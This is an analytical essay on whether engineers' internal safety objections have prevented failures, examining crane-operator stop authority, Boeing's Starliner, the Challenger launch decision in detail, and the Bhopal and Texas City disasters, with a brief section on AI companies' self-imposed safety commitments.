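# Whether Engineers' Internal Dissent Has Prevented Failures in Safety-Critical Industries

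## How an engineer's objection can change a decision

Internal dissent is a safety objection that staff or contractors raise within the organization whose decision they oppose. For example, an engineer might argue against a launch, or a plant operator against restarting a reactor that has been behaving oddly. Researchers call this "safety voice", which *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) defines as speaking up about safety to prevent accidents and physical harm. Most engineering societies put public safety first in their codes of ethics, according to *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, so for many engineers such an objection is close to a professional duty.

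It is hard to establish whether an engineer's objection works. After a disaster, investigators collect the memos and question the people involved, and the public learns who objected and who went ahead anyway. That is why the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 are well known. When an objection succeeds, a launch slips by a few weeks, somebody replaces a part, the flight goes well, and nobody holds an inquiry. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability "a dynamic non-event" in a 1987 paper, and *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026) traces the phrase back to him. The phrase means that people work at reliability all the time, and the result is that nothing happens. In a passage reproduced in *Can safety be defined as reliability*, Weick adds that people "see nothing when reliability is accomplished" and so underrate how hard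 it is to achieve.

Accident reports cover only the occasions that ended badly, so they include few objections that worked and can't show how often managers ignore warnings or how often the people who give them are right. Lists of famous whistleblowers have the opposite bias. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew their cases at random from two such lists, and they acknowledge that every case involves a tip that succeeded. Tips that came to nothing, and wrongdoing that no one reported, often stay out of public view. Combining accident reports with whistleblower lists therefore does not produce a success rate.

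### From a doubt to a decision

It helps to follow an objection from the beginning, since it can fail at several places and the remedy depends on which.

Someone first has to notice a danger, and the signs are rarely obvious. Flight safety investigators, for example, must judge early which of many close calls matter. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes how a wrong judgement can leave a risk hidden deep in the organization. Whoever notices the danger then needs to turn unease into evidence that a colleague can check, such as a measurement, a calculation or a photograph of a worn seal. This is often the hardest part, because the equipment may never have been tested in the conditions that worry the engineer most, so the data that would settle the argument do not exist yet.

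The engineer then has to voice the objection, at some personal risk. Employers retaliated against between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. Those were well-known cases, many of them about fraud or other wrongdoing unrelated to engineering, so the figure does not apply to an engineer who speaks up in a design meeting, but it gives some idea of what a cautious employee might fear.

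An objection achieves little if it goes to someone who can't act on it. *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System*, a review of research on patient safety, found that only 43 of the 294 articles it gathered defined "speaking up". The review's own definition includes raising the concern with someone who has the power to address it. That condition separates two failures that popular accounts of disasters tend to treat as one. In one, the person in charge hears the objection and goes ahead anyway. In the other, a middle manager softens the objection or leaves it out of the briefing, so the person in charge never hears it. A better way to reach the person in charge would help only with the second.

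To change a decision, an objection that reaches the decision-maker must either persuade that person or block the decision. If it does neither, the engineer can give up or escalate by taking the objection past their own managers to senior leaders, a regulator, legislators or the press. Decades ago, one professional society's code of ethics instructed engineers to report safety violations to outside authorities if they found no recourse at work, according to Scientific American. People seem to escalate gradually. Half of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report to somebody outside the organization, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider.

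### A crane operator's right to refuse

The formal rules can matter a lot. Suppose a construction crane operator is about to lift a bundle of steel beams and thinks it looks heavier than stated on the delivery note.

The lift is a decision point, a scheduled moment when someone must say yes before work continues. Launch reviews and product releases are others. They give a dissenter a time and place to raise a doubt, whereas a hazard that grows a little every month may never come up for decision. For lifts in the US, OSHA's *Operation*, a federal workplace-safety regulation, requires the operator to verify that the load is within the crane's rated capacity, so the decision rests on a number rather than a vague feeling that the bundle looks heavy. The operator can get the weight from a recognised source, such as the manufacturer, calculate it from the beams' dimensions, or begin hoisting with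 a measuring device on the crane. If the device reads more than 75% of the maximum rated capacity at the longest reach the lift will need, the operator must not proceed until the weight is confirmed from a reliable source.

The crane operator also holds a veto, a formal right to stop a decision by withholding consent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority to stop operation* (2011) gives the operator authority, whenever there is a safety concern, to refuse loads "until a qualified person has determined that safety has been assured". The operator can therefore stop a lift without first changing a manager's mind, which an ordinary objector would have to do.

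The wording also settles whether the burden of proof falls on those who say the lift is safe or those who say it is not. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2010), which explains the rule, defines a "concern" as a good-faith belief that safety may be in jeopardy, so the operator need not show that the crane will tip over. The qualified person, someone with recognised credentials or extensive experience, must either find that there is no hazard or ensure that it has been removed. The burden of proof may not matter much when evidence is plentiful, but it can decide the outcome by itself when evidence is thin, as it tends to be with new equipment or unusual conditions. If nobody can establish what the beams weigh, for example, this rule keeps them on the ground, while the opposite rule would allow the lift. The Challenger engineers were arguing under something close to that opposite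 rule.

Two commenters wanted to limit this power to suspected violations of the crane regulations, and one of them thought the wording was vague enough to invite abuse. OSHA refused, arguing that no set of rules anticipates every hazard and that an operator who had to work out which clause applied might hesitate when delay was dangerous. This reasoning seems right to the extent that good faith can be judged, though it means accepting some stoppages that turn out to be unnecessary.

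The committee that drafted the rule considered employers who pressure operators into unsafe lifts a significant problem in the industry, so the regulations also forbid an employer to require a lift above rated capacity. But a commenter pointed out that the employer could pressure the qualified person instead. OSHA answered that it knew of no further measure that would help. The operator can stop a lift, but the qualified person can restart it, so the protection depends on that person's independence.

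Operators can also escalate their concerns. Under industry standards, they should raise a concern with a supervisor before proceeding, and if they get nowhere on site, they can complain to OSHA. Anyone else who becomes aware of a safety problem must give the stop signal, and the operator must obey it. Companies in other industries have a similar rule, called stop-work authority, that lets any worker halt a task they think is unsafe.

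### What would count as prevention

Suppose the operator refuses, the crew splits the bundle into two lifts, and no one is hurt. The refusal prevented an accident only if it changed the decision and the accident would otherwise have happened.

Both claims are about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. The foreman might have split the bundle anyway because the truck was badly placed. Managers often have several reasons to delay, such as weather, late parts and an unfinished test, so an engineer who objected in the same week may get credit for a delay that would have happened without the objection. The crane might also have lifted the full load safely.

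The possible outcomes fit in a small table. "Real" here means that going ahead would have ended in failure.

| | Danger real | Danger not real |
|---|---|---|
| Objection heeded | No failure. Looks like a delay that may or may not have been necessary. | No failure. Looks exactly the same. |
| Objection overruled | Failure. Investigators look for warnings and find this one. | No failure. People forget the objection, or remember the objector as someone who worried too much. |

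Three of the four boxes end without an accident. Only an overruled objection to a real danger produces wreckage and an official reason to go back through the files. An outsider cannot tell the two boxes in the top row apart, because a prevented disaster and a pointless delay leave the same traces. The lower-right box, which holds overruled objections to dangers that weren't real, can fill up unnoticed over the years and affect how managers treat the next objection. A manager who has overruled ten people without incident may have learned the wrong lesson from it.

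An organization can err by going ahead when it should have stopped, or by stopping when it could safely have gone ahead. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) built a theory of organizational reliability around these two errors, which statisticians call type I and type II, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. Whether organizations should listen to dissenters more often depends on the balance between the two errors, and judging that requires some idea of how often dissenters are right.

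The table also oversimplifies, because most dangers involve chance. A faulty part may survive nine flights and fail on the tenth. An objection that gets such a part taken out of service reduces the risk even if the next flight would have landed safely, which is a real benefit but less than prevention in the strict sense.

### Strong and weak evidence

In the most common evidence of prevention, engineers objected, managers delayed, and the eventual launch or restart went well. This is also the weakest evidence, because a safe outcome barely helps show whether the delay allowed someone to fix a lethal fault or there had never been a fault. One would expect it in either case.

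Strong evidence that a fault was real comes when it later shows up in a test or in use with nobody aboard. If engineers object to a valve, managers remove it, and it then bursts on a test bench at normal pressure, there is little doubt that the engineers were right. A crack found in the removed part is weaker evidence, since cracked parts sometimes hold. Organizations seldom collect either kind of evidence, because the crew usually replaces the suspect part and throws it away, and so can never learn whether it would have failed. Proof that the fault was real meets only half of the definition. Showing that the objection changed the decision takes different evidence, such as minutes of the meeting or testimony from the person who decided.

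Boeing's Starliner capsule provides mixed evidence that an engineer's objection can change a decision, although the case looks strong at first. In June 2024, five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it carried two NASA astronauts toward the International Space Station. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Engineers and managers then argued over whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. After reviewing flight data and running ground tests, NASA decided to bring it back empty, and it landed in New Mexico that September (NASA, 2026).

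During the descent another thruster failed, leaving the capsule with one backup for that axis of control. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that losing this backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew". The uncrewed flight had therefore exposed a fault that could have killed people.

Caution is warranted because the backup worked and the capsule landed safely, so two astronauts on board would presumably have survived. The dispute was also about different thrusters. Those were in the service module, where investigators suspected vaporizing propellant and deformed Teflon parts in the valves, while the one that failed on the way down was in the crew module, where the leading theory is corrosion, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). People who distrusted the capsule were right that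 NASA did not understand it well enough, but they had not predicted this failure.

It is unclear whether dissent changed NASA's decision on Starliner. Some people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The Space Review reports that one compared opposing the programme's view to "pushing a rock uphill", and that staff perceived leaders as dismissive of dissenting views. NASA eventually chose the cautious option, either because of the objections or because of the test data, which may have led to the same choice with little help from dissenters. The case is decent evidence that the cautious decision was right, but much weaker evidence that dissent produced it.

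### Rules that a company writes for itself

The same question now comes up about companies that build advanced AI, where staff who object have less to point to than a crane operator with a load chart. An AI developer's safety commitments are public promises about testing, safeguards or conditions for continuing, and they are largely self-imposed. The companies' safety frameworks vary in how enforceable they are and typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Since then, legal requirements have begun to arrive in the United States and Europe.

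Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute also wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and it could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Because outsiders have so little control over these companies, employees are among the few people who could notice a broken commitment in time and object to it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*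 (2026). The three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, and OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

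## The Challenger launch: an objection that had to prove the danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because of the cold. By midnight the company's executives had withdrawn the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the seals in a joint of the right booster had failed, the same seals the engineers had worried about.

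### The joint and its seals

Each booster was too long to ship in one piece from Utah to Florida, so Thiokol sent it by rail in segments, and crews stacked them at the launch site. At each of these "field joints", a steel tongue on one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster in the gap between tongue and groove, and putty shielded them from the burning propellant. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring against the steel and seal the gap. The secondary O-ring sat behind it as a backup.

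In a 1977 test, the casing bulged under pressure and the joint's tongue and groove bent apart, leaving a gap that the O-rings might not fill. Thiokol had expected the joint to do the opposite. Leon Ray and John Miller, two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, pressed for a redesign and by 1979 were calling Thiokol's design "completely unacceptable". Their managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because full-scale test firings kept succeeding, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter by Dunar and Waring in Marshall's own history. Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall that Ray and Miller had been right about the secondary O-ring, and NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup. But nearly everyone involved still believed that the secondary O-ring would work as a backup almost every time.

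The O-rings had to seal quickly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's O-ring specialists, told the Rogers Commission that the rings could keep contact with the metal for about the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, but that a ring that hadn't sealed by then was unlikely to. Cold stiffens the rubber and thickens the grease, so the ring moves later. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

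Engineers found the first scorched O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The original standard allowed no erosion. After more damage in early 1984, Marshall calculated that the next flight could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. A ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, so the review board accepted the flight.

The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F. Hot gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints (a failure engineers call blow-by) and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made erosion more likely but still rated the joints acceptable. On a flight that April, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint, which had a related design, never sealed, and the gas eroded its backup too. Marshall then imposed a formal constraint, which should have stopped launches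 until someone fixed the problem or showed that it was safe to fly. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, warning that if a field joint failed in the same way, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order—loss of human life". He wanted a proper team to work on the seals. The memo had some effect. An attempt to form a team had virtually failed on 19 July, but the official team first met on 15 August, according to an entry from Boisjoly's notebook on the Online Ethics Center website. But his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and Dunar and Waring write that no Marshall official saw the alarmed memos that team members sent to Thiokol's management. Five of the company's 2,500 engineers worked on the team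 full-time. In October its manager, Robert Ebeling, began an appeal with the word "HELP!"

At a briefing on 19 August, Marshall and Thiokol told headquarters that the field joint was their highest concern and proposed a redesign that would take 27 months. They also concluded that the shuttle could safely keep flying in the meantime. Thiokol's draft conclusions had included a sentence saying that low temperatures aggravated the sealing problem, and Marshall evidently told the company to delete it.

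### The night before the launch

Crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. When Ebeling heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight, he called Thiokol's engineers together, and they agreed that this was far below anything in their data. He then telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald obtained a forecast of 26°F for launch time and asked for Lund to be involved, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

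Participants in a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, understood it differently. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. He told Marshall's director about them but did not tell Aldrich.

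The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected about 30 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. It served as an improvised flight readiness review, the NASA meeting at which each group declares itself "go" or "no-go" for a launch. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He said he couldn't, but he knew the conditions were "away from goodness".

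Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning. Mulloy objected that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint and that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent one. Mulloy's question "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" became famous, though he later said people had taken it out of context.

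Hardy also said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so in practice Thiokol could have stopped the launch just by maintaining that objection.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, and the group in Utah talked for half an hour. According to Boisjoly's account, *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, began by saying softly that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another seal engineer, sketched the joint for the executives once more, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four executives agreed among themselves to recommend launching. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour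 of launching.

Lund's testimony to the Rogers Commission, probably the most important in the case, shows that the burden of proof had moved to the people who opposed the launch. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening the company found itself trying to show that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

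No one could have met that burden. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held the next morning, so a proof that cold joints always fail would have been wrong. The engineers had grounds for the weaker claim that the risk was higher than before, and that should have been enough.

Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Mulloy said that Marshall never asked Thiokol to prove the O-rings would fail, and a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report Russell's view but reply that NASA was about to fire the boosters below their certified limit of 40°F. They argue that it is hard to see how anyone could have called the boosters ready without assuming that the flight would succeed unless somebody proved otherwise.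 Mulloy read the 40°F limit as applying to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald told him that this was "asinine", because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. McDonald's argument seems stronger.

When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was so upset that he did not remember the question. Marshall's managers therefore did not learn that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Hardy also did not learn that Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, agreed with them. Powers had told two superiors that it was too cold, but neither raised it on the call. Powers said afterwards, "You don't override your chain of command."

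McDonald went on arguing at the launch site. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range. They replied that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. McDonald, whom Thiokol later demoted and then reinstated, is also remembered for refusing to sign the launch recommendation. The commission's chapter on the decision touches on this only where Mulloy denies knowing of anyone asking McDonald to sign and says that Kilminster signed all such documents. Kilminster did sign this one, and because his signature was enough, a refusal by McDonald could not block the launch.

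### What senior officials heard

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed the booster recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but not the O-rings. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the O-ring issue was a matter for his level of management, that the participants had settled it, and that it broke no launch rule. At 5 a.m. the two men told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was not in the chain of officials who approved launches.

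The people in that chain did not know about the argument. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, told the commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's objection before the launch. So did the launch director, Gene Thomas, who added that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. Thiokol's executives heard the engineers' objection and overruled it, and it never reached the NASA officials who could have stopped the countdown.

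A separate objection about ice did reach Aldrich. Crews had left water trickling through the launch pad's pipes to keep them from freezing, and thick ice had formed on the tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that pieces would strike the heat-protection tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting one of them, Robert Glaysher, put it more gently, saying that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's engineers had just reported that the ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich took Glaysher's words as a reservation. Aldrich recalled that Glaysher did not ask or insist that NASA hold the launch.

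Challenger lifted off at 11:38. The commission later found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and concluded that ice did not cause the accident. It also criticized NASA for apparently requiring another contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. But Rockwell's managers share the blame for the confusion. A plain "no-go" would have forced Aldrich either to stop the launch or to openly overrule the orbiter's builder.

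### What the flight record could have shown

Thiokol's engineers were right but had little evidence. In their best experiment, Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates slightly apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the rubber kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The engineers could also compare two flights. The one at 53°F had left jet-black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while one at 75°F in October 1985 had left paler soot along a shorter arc. Boisjoly took the difference as a sign that cold had let more gas through.

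Some evidence also weakened the engineers' objection. Four ground firings with the O-rings at around 50°F had produced no blow-by, and an O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. The flight at 75°F had suffered blow-by despite the warm weather. McDonald conceded to the Rogers Commission in a closed session that a lot of the data was inconclusive, because the second-worst blow-by in a field joint had occurred at about the highest launch temperature.

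The missing evidence was in the flights on which nothing had gone wrong. Dunar and Waring give these counts for the 24 launches before Challenger:

| Launch temperature | Damage to field-joint O-rings | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The right-hand column shows that most warm flights came back undamaged and no cool flight did. Someone who looks only at the damaged flights sees four cool ones and three warm ones, and may reasonably conclude that damage happens in any weather. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coolest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 0.5%.

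The Rogers Commission printed two plots to make this point, one with only the damaged flights and one with all of them. Dunar and Waring found that none of Thiokol's charts plotted damage against temperature in this way, though some teaching materials, such as the statistics text *Case study*, describe the first plot as one the engineers presented at the teleconference. The participants argued about two damaged flights and never looked at the rest together.

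Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out the risk in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using the 23 earlier flights for which data existed. They used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the probability of heat damage at temperature *t*, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta t$$

The data determine the constants α and β. A negative β means that damage becomes less likely as the temperature rises, and the logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The three statisticians fitted one version to the number of damaged O-rings out of six on each flight, and another to whether each flight had any damage. They found strong evidence that temperature affected the damage.

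Most damaged O-rings still sealed, so disaster was less likely than damage. To estimate the chance of disaster, Dalal and his colleagues made a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the steps that lead to an accident. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure in a field joint at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first figure is rough because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The University of Waterloo uses their introduction to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of a data set.

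At the estimated 13% risk, Challenger would have survived about seven launches in eight. Even a 2% risk is very high for a vehicle with people aboard, and over another 24 flights it would add up to a 38% chance of at least one disaster. Heeding the engineers would probably have saved this crew, but the joint would have remained unsafe until it was redesigned.

Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that a better chart could have stopped the launch. He calculated that Thiokol's 13 charts left out 92% of the temperature data, and none of the charts showed damage in relation to temperature. He wrote that with the right scatterplot, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

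Robison and colleagues, including Boisjoly, replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's plot. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, and when Boisjoly asked in September 1985 for the air temperatures at the other launches, he did not receive them. Robison and colleagues also accused Tufte of mixing O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ a lot. On the coldest flight, the O-rings were at 53°F although the air had warmed to 64°F. Tufte's vertical axis also combines several kinds of damage, whereas the engineers feared blow-by in particular, because a ring that never seals burns away much faster than one that has sealed.

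Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point about the missing data is strong, and it is unfair to blame the engineers for failing to draw that plot in an afternoon. The paper's suggestion that nobody needed a scatterplot to see the risk is less convincing. Experienced people on the call did not see it, and Lund gave way because he could not prove his case. He might have held his position if he had had a table of all the flights. But the time to compile one was in the months after the cold flight of January 1985, when either Thiokol or Marshall could have done it.

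### Why they launched

The Rogers Commission blamed failed communication and poor management. It thought the officials in charge were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Commission's account best explains what happened after 10:30 p.m., when four executives made the decision without their engineers and two Marshall managers then spoke to Aldrich without mentioning the dispute.

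Some evidence supports the idea of commercial pressure. According to Dunar and Waring, the commission overlooked a threat to Thiokol's monopoly, NASA's announcement in December that it would seek a second supplier of boosters. They also cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's calculation that Thiokol could earn up to 14% of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record. But Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him.

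The commission's reading is less convincing for the years before the launch. The commission itself judged that what headquarters heard about the erosion in August 1985 was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the shuttle kept flying.

Vaughan explains those years better. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that the managers were following rules they had built up with the engineers, not knowingly gambling with lives. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept, step by step, a fault that the original design did not allow. The joint's history fits this closely. The standard went from no erosion to a calculated amount of erosion, and then to blow-by. By late 1985 Mulloy was describing new damage to headquarters as "within previously accepted experience", and in January he listed no anomalies for a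 flight with eroded O-rings. Thiokol's engineers had also taken part, by certifying the joints as acceptable after the flight at 53°F.

According to Vaughan, the engineers' case on 27 January looked weak because it broke rules that everyone, including the engineers, had accepted. Those rules required numbers, and Boisjoly had told the meeting that he had none. The engineers' acceptance of the rules also helps to explain why they gave up. Boisjoly told the commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide.

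But Vaughan's reading makes the evening sound more routine than it seemed to some who were there. A Marshall engineer wrote in his notes, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC is Marshall and MTI is Thiokol). Marshall's resident manager at the launch site was also surprised that the center was less cautious than its contractor. He thought Reinartz and Mulloy should have told Aldrich, and said that "we had always done it before". If Marshall had been applying the shared rules in the ordinary way, people who had worked under those rules for years should not have been surprised.

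Dunar and Waring defend Marshall's managers more directly. They argue that the commission judged the managers with hindsight and dismissed their account that they had studied the joint, believed it safe and reported it as safe. This fits the evidence that Marshall was not hiding the problem. In July 1985 the center ordered 72 steel casing segments with a feature to stop the joint from bending apart, and it helped to brief headquarters the next month. Dunar and Waring's official history deserves some caution because it relies heavily on interviews with the people under criticism. But it also reports the waivers that Marshall failed to pass on, and it admits that the managers' confidence "rested on weak engineering analysis".

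Their account is wrong that managers who believed the joint was safe could not have prevented the accident. Hardy believed it was safe, but he still said he would not launch if Thiokol objected. If Thiokol's executives had kept to their first recommendation, the shuttle would not have launched that morning, even if no one at Marshall had changed his mind about the O-rings.

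## Chemical plants and oil wells: warnings about dangers that built up slowly

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch knew which decision they had to change and roughly how many hours they had. In a chemical plant or refinery, danger often builds up over years through small savings, such as a postponed repair or a job left vacant after a retirement. Managers approve each saving separately, so an engineer worried about their combined effect may have no single decision to oppose.

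Suppose a plant has three safeguards against a toxic leak, and each fails independently one time in ten. The chance that all three fail together is one in 1,000. If managers switch one off to save money, the chance rises to one in 100, and if a second goes out for repair, it rises to one in ten. People can easily miss this change because, on a day without a leak, the plant runs as before and costs a little less. Managers must therefore weigh a warning about the safeguards against a saving that appears in this year's accounts.

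A request for money is also easier to grant in part than a request to cancel a launch, which a manager must either accept or refuse. A manager can restore part of a budget and feel that they have listened.

### Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Late on 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid, and started a reaction that heated the tank until gas escaped through its relief system. Up to 40 tons drifted over the neighbouring streets, and by morning thousands of people were dead. *Lessons from Bhopal* (2014), an anniversary issue of a chemical engineers' bulletin, calls it the world's worst industrial accident on record.

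Several safeguards were out of use that night. The plant had shut down the refrigeration for its MIC, according to the news site BTW Media. *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019) reports that the scrubber meant to neutralize escaping gas and the flare meant to burn it were both under maintenance, and that the water curtain did not reach high enough. Working equipment might have made the release smaller or slower, though nobody can be sure it would have contained so large a release.

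Staff had raised the alarm years earlier. A leak of phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make MIC, killed a worker in December 1981. Another leak soon afterwards put about two dozen people in hospital, and workers protested. In May 1982 engineers from the American parent company audited the plant and warned that equipment failure or poor maintenance could release toxic gas from the MIC unit. But the plant was allowed to keep running before anyone had dealt with their findings. The audit also covered only the plant's condition at the time. According to *UCC's Report*, a critique from a campaign group, the refrigeration had been off for about five months when the disaster happened, so the auditors could not have objected to its shutdown.

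In September 1984 Union Carbide's management received a warning that came much closer to what happened. Its safety surveyors had visited the company's MIC unit at Institute, West Virginia, whose blueprints had been used for the Bhopal plant. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, a process-safety analysis, they described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the MIC storage tanks. Less than three months later, water started such a reaction at Bhopal. *UCC's Report*, written by campaigners, asks why the parent company did not alert its subsidiary. If it didn't, this warning never reached the people who ran the Bhopal tanks.

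The plant's managers could have stopped storing large amounts of MIC while the safeguards were out of use. Headquarters could have ordered them to stop, or at least passed on the September warning. The workers who had protested had no comparable power over the plant.

Union Carbide has blamed sabotage, saying that a worker deliberately connected a water hose to the tank and that no safety system can protect against such an act. According to the reference work *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the company's first investigators had limited access to documents and staff, and the company later arranged the publication of further findings by an engineer named Kalelkar in 1988. The Bhopal trial court instead accepted that water from a pipe-washing job had flowed back through badly isolated pipes into a tank that had lost its nitrogen pressure. BTW Media found nothing in the public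 record to justify a finding of sabotage, but it considers the water's exact route still in dispute.

The court's version seems more likely, since operators were washing pipes that evening and the company had an obvious interest in blaming one individual. Under either account, an objection to running the plant without the refrigeration, scrubber and flare would have been right, because those systems were there to limit a release however the water got in.

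### Texas City

People at nearly every level of BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, including its top manager, had warned of danger there. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a blowdown stack, an outdated vent that opened straight into the air, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. All 15 died in or near trailers, some only 121 feet from the blowdown drum, according to a summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

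The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the Texas City refinery's decline back to the 1990s. Maintenance spending there fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP then merged with Amoco, and its chief executive told every business unit to cut cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one BP refinery thought this unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in a year, partly by reducing inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. The refusal shows that a manager could resist the order, but not that resisting prevented an accident.

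In 2002 BP's own analysts blamed the refinery's poor condition on the maintenance cuts. They said its staff tended to accept cuts "without challenge" and did not speak up when the equipment deteriorated. Soon afterwards, BP's refining executives in London declared a financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded ordered further savings, including a halt to new training courses. Auditors returned in 2003 and found that budgets were too small to deal with known risks. The site leader was disappointed because many of the same problems had come up before.

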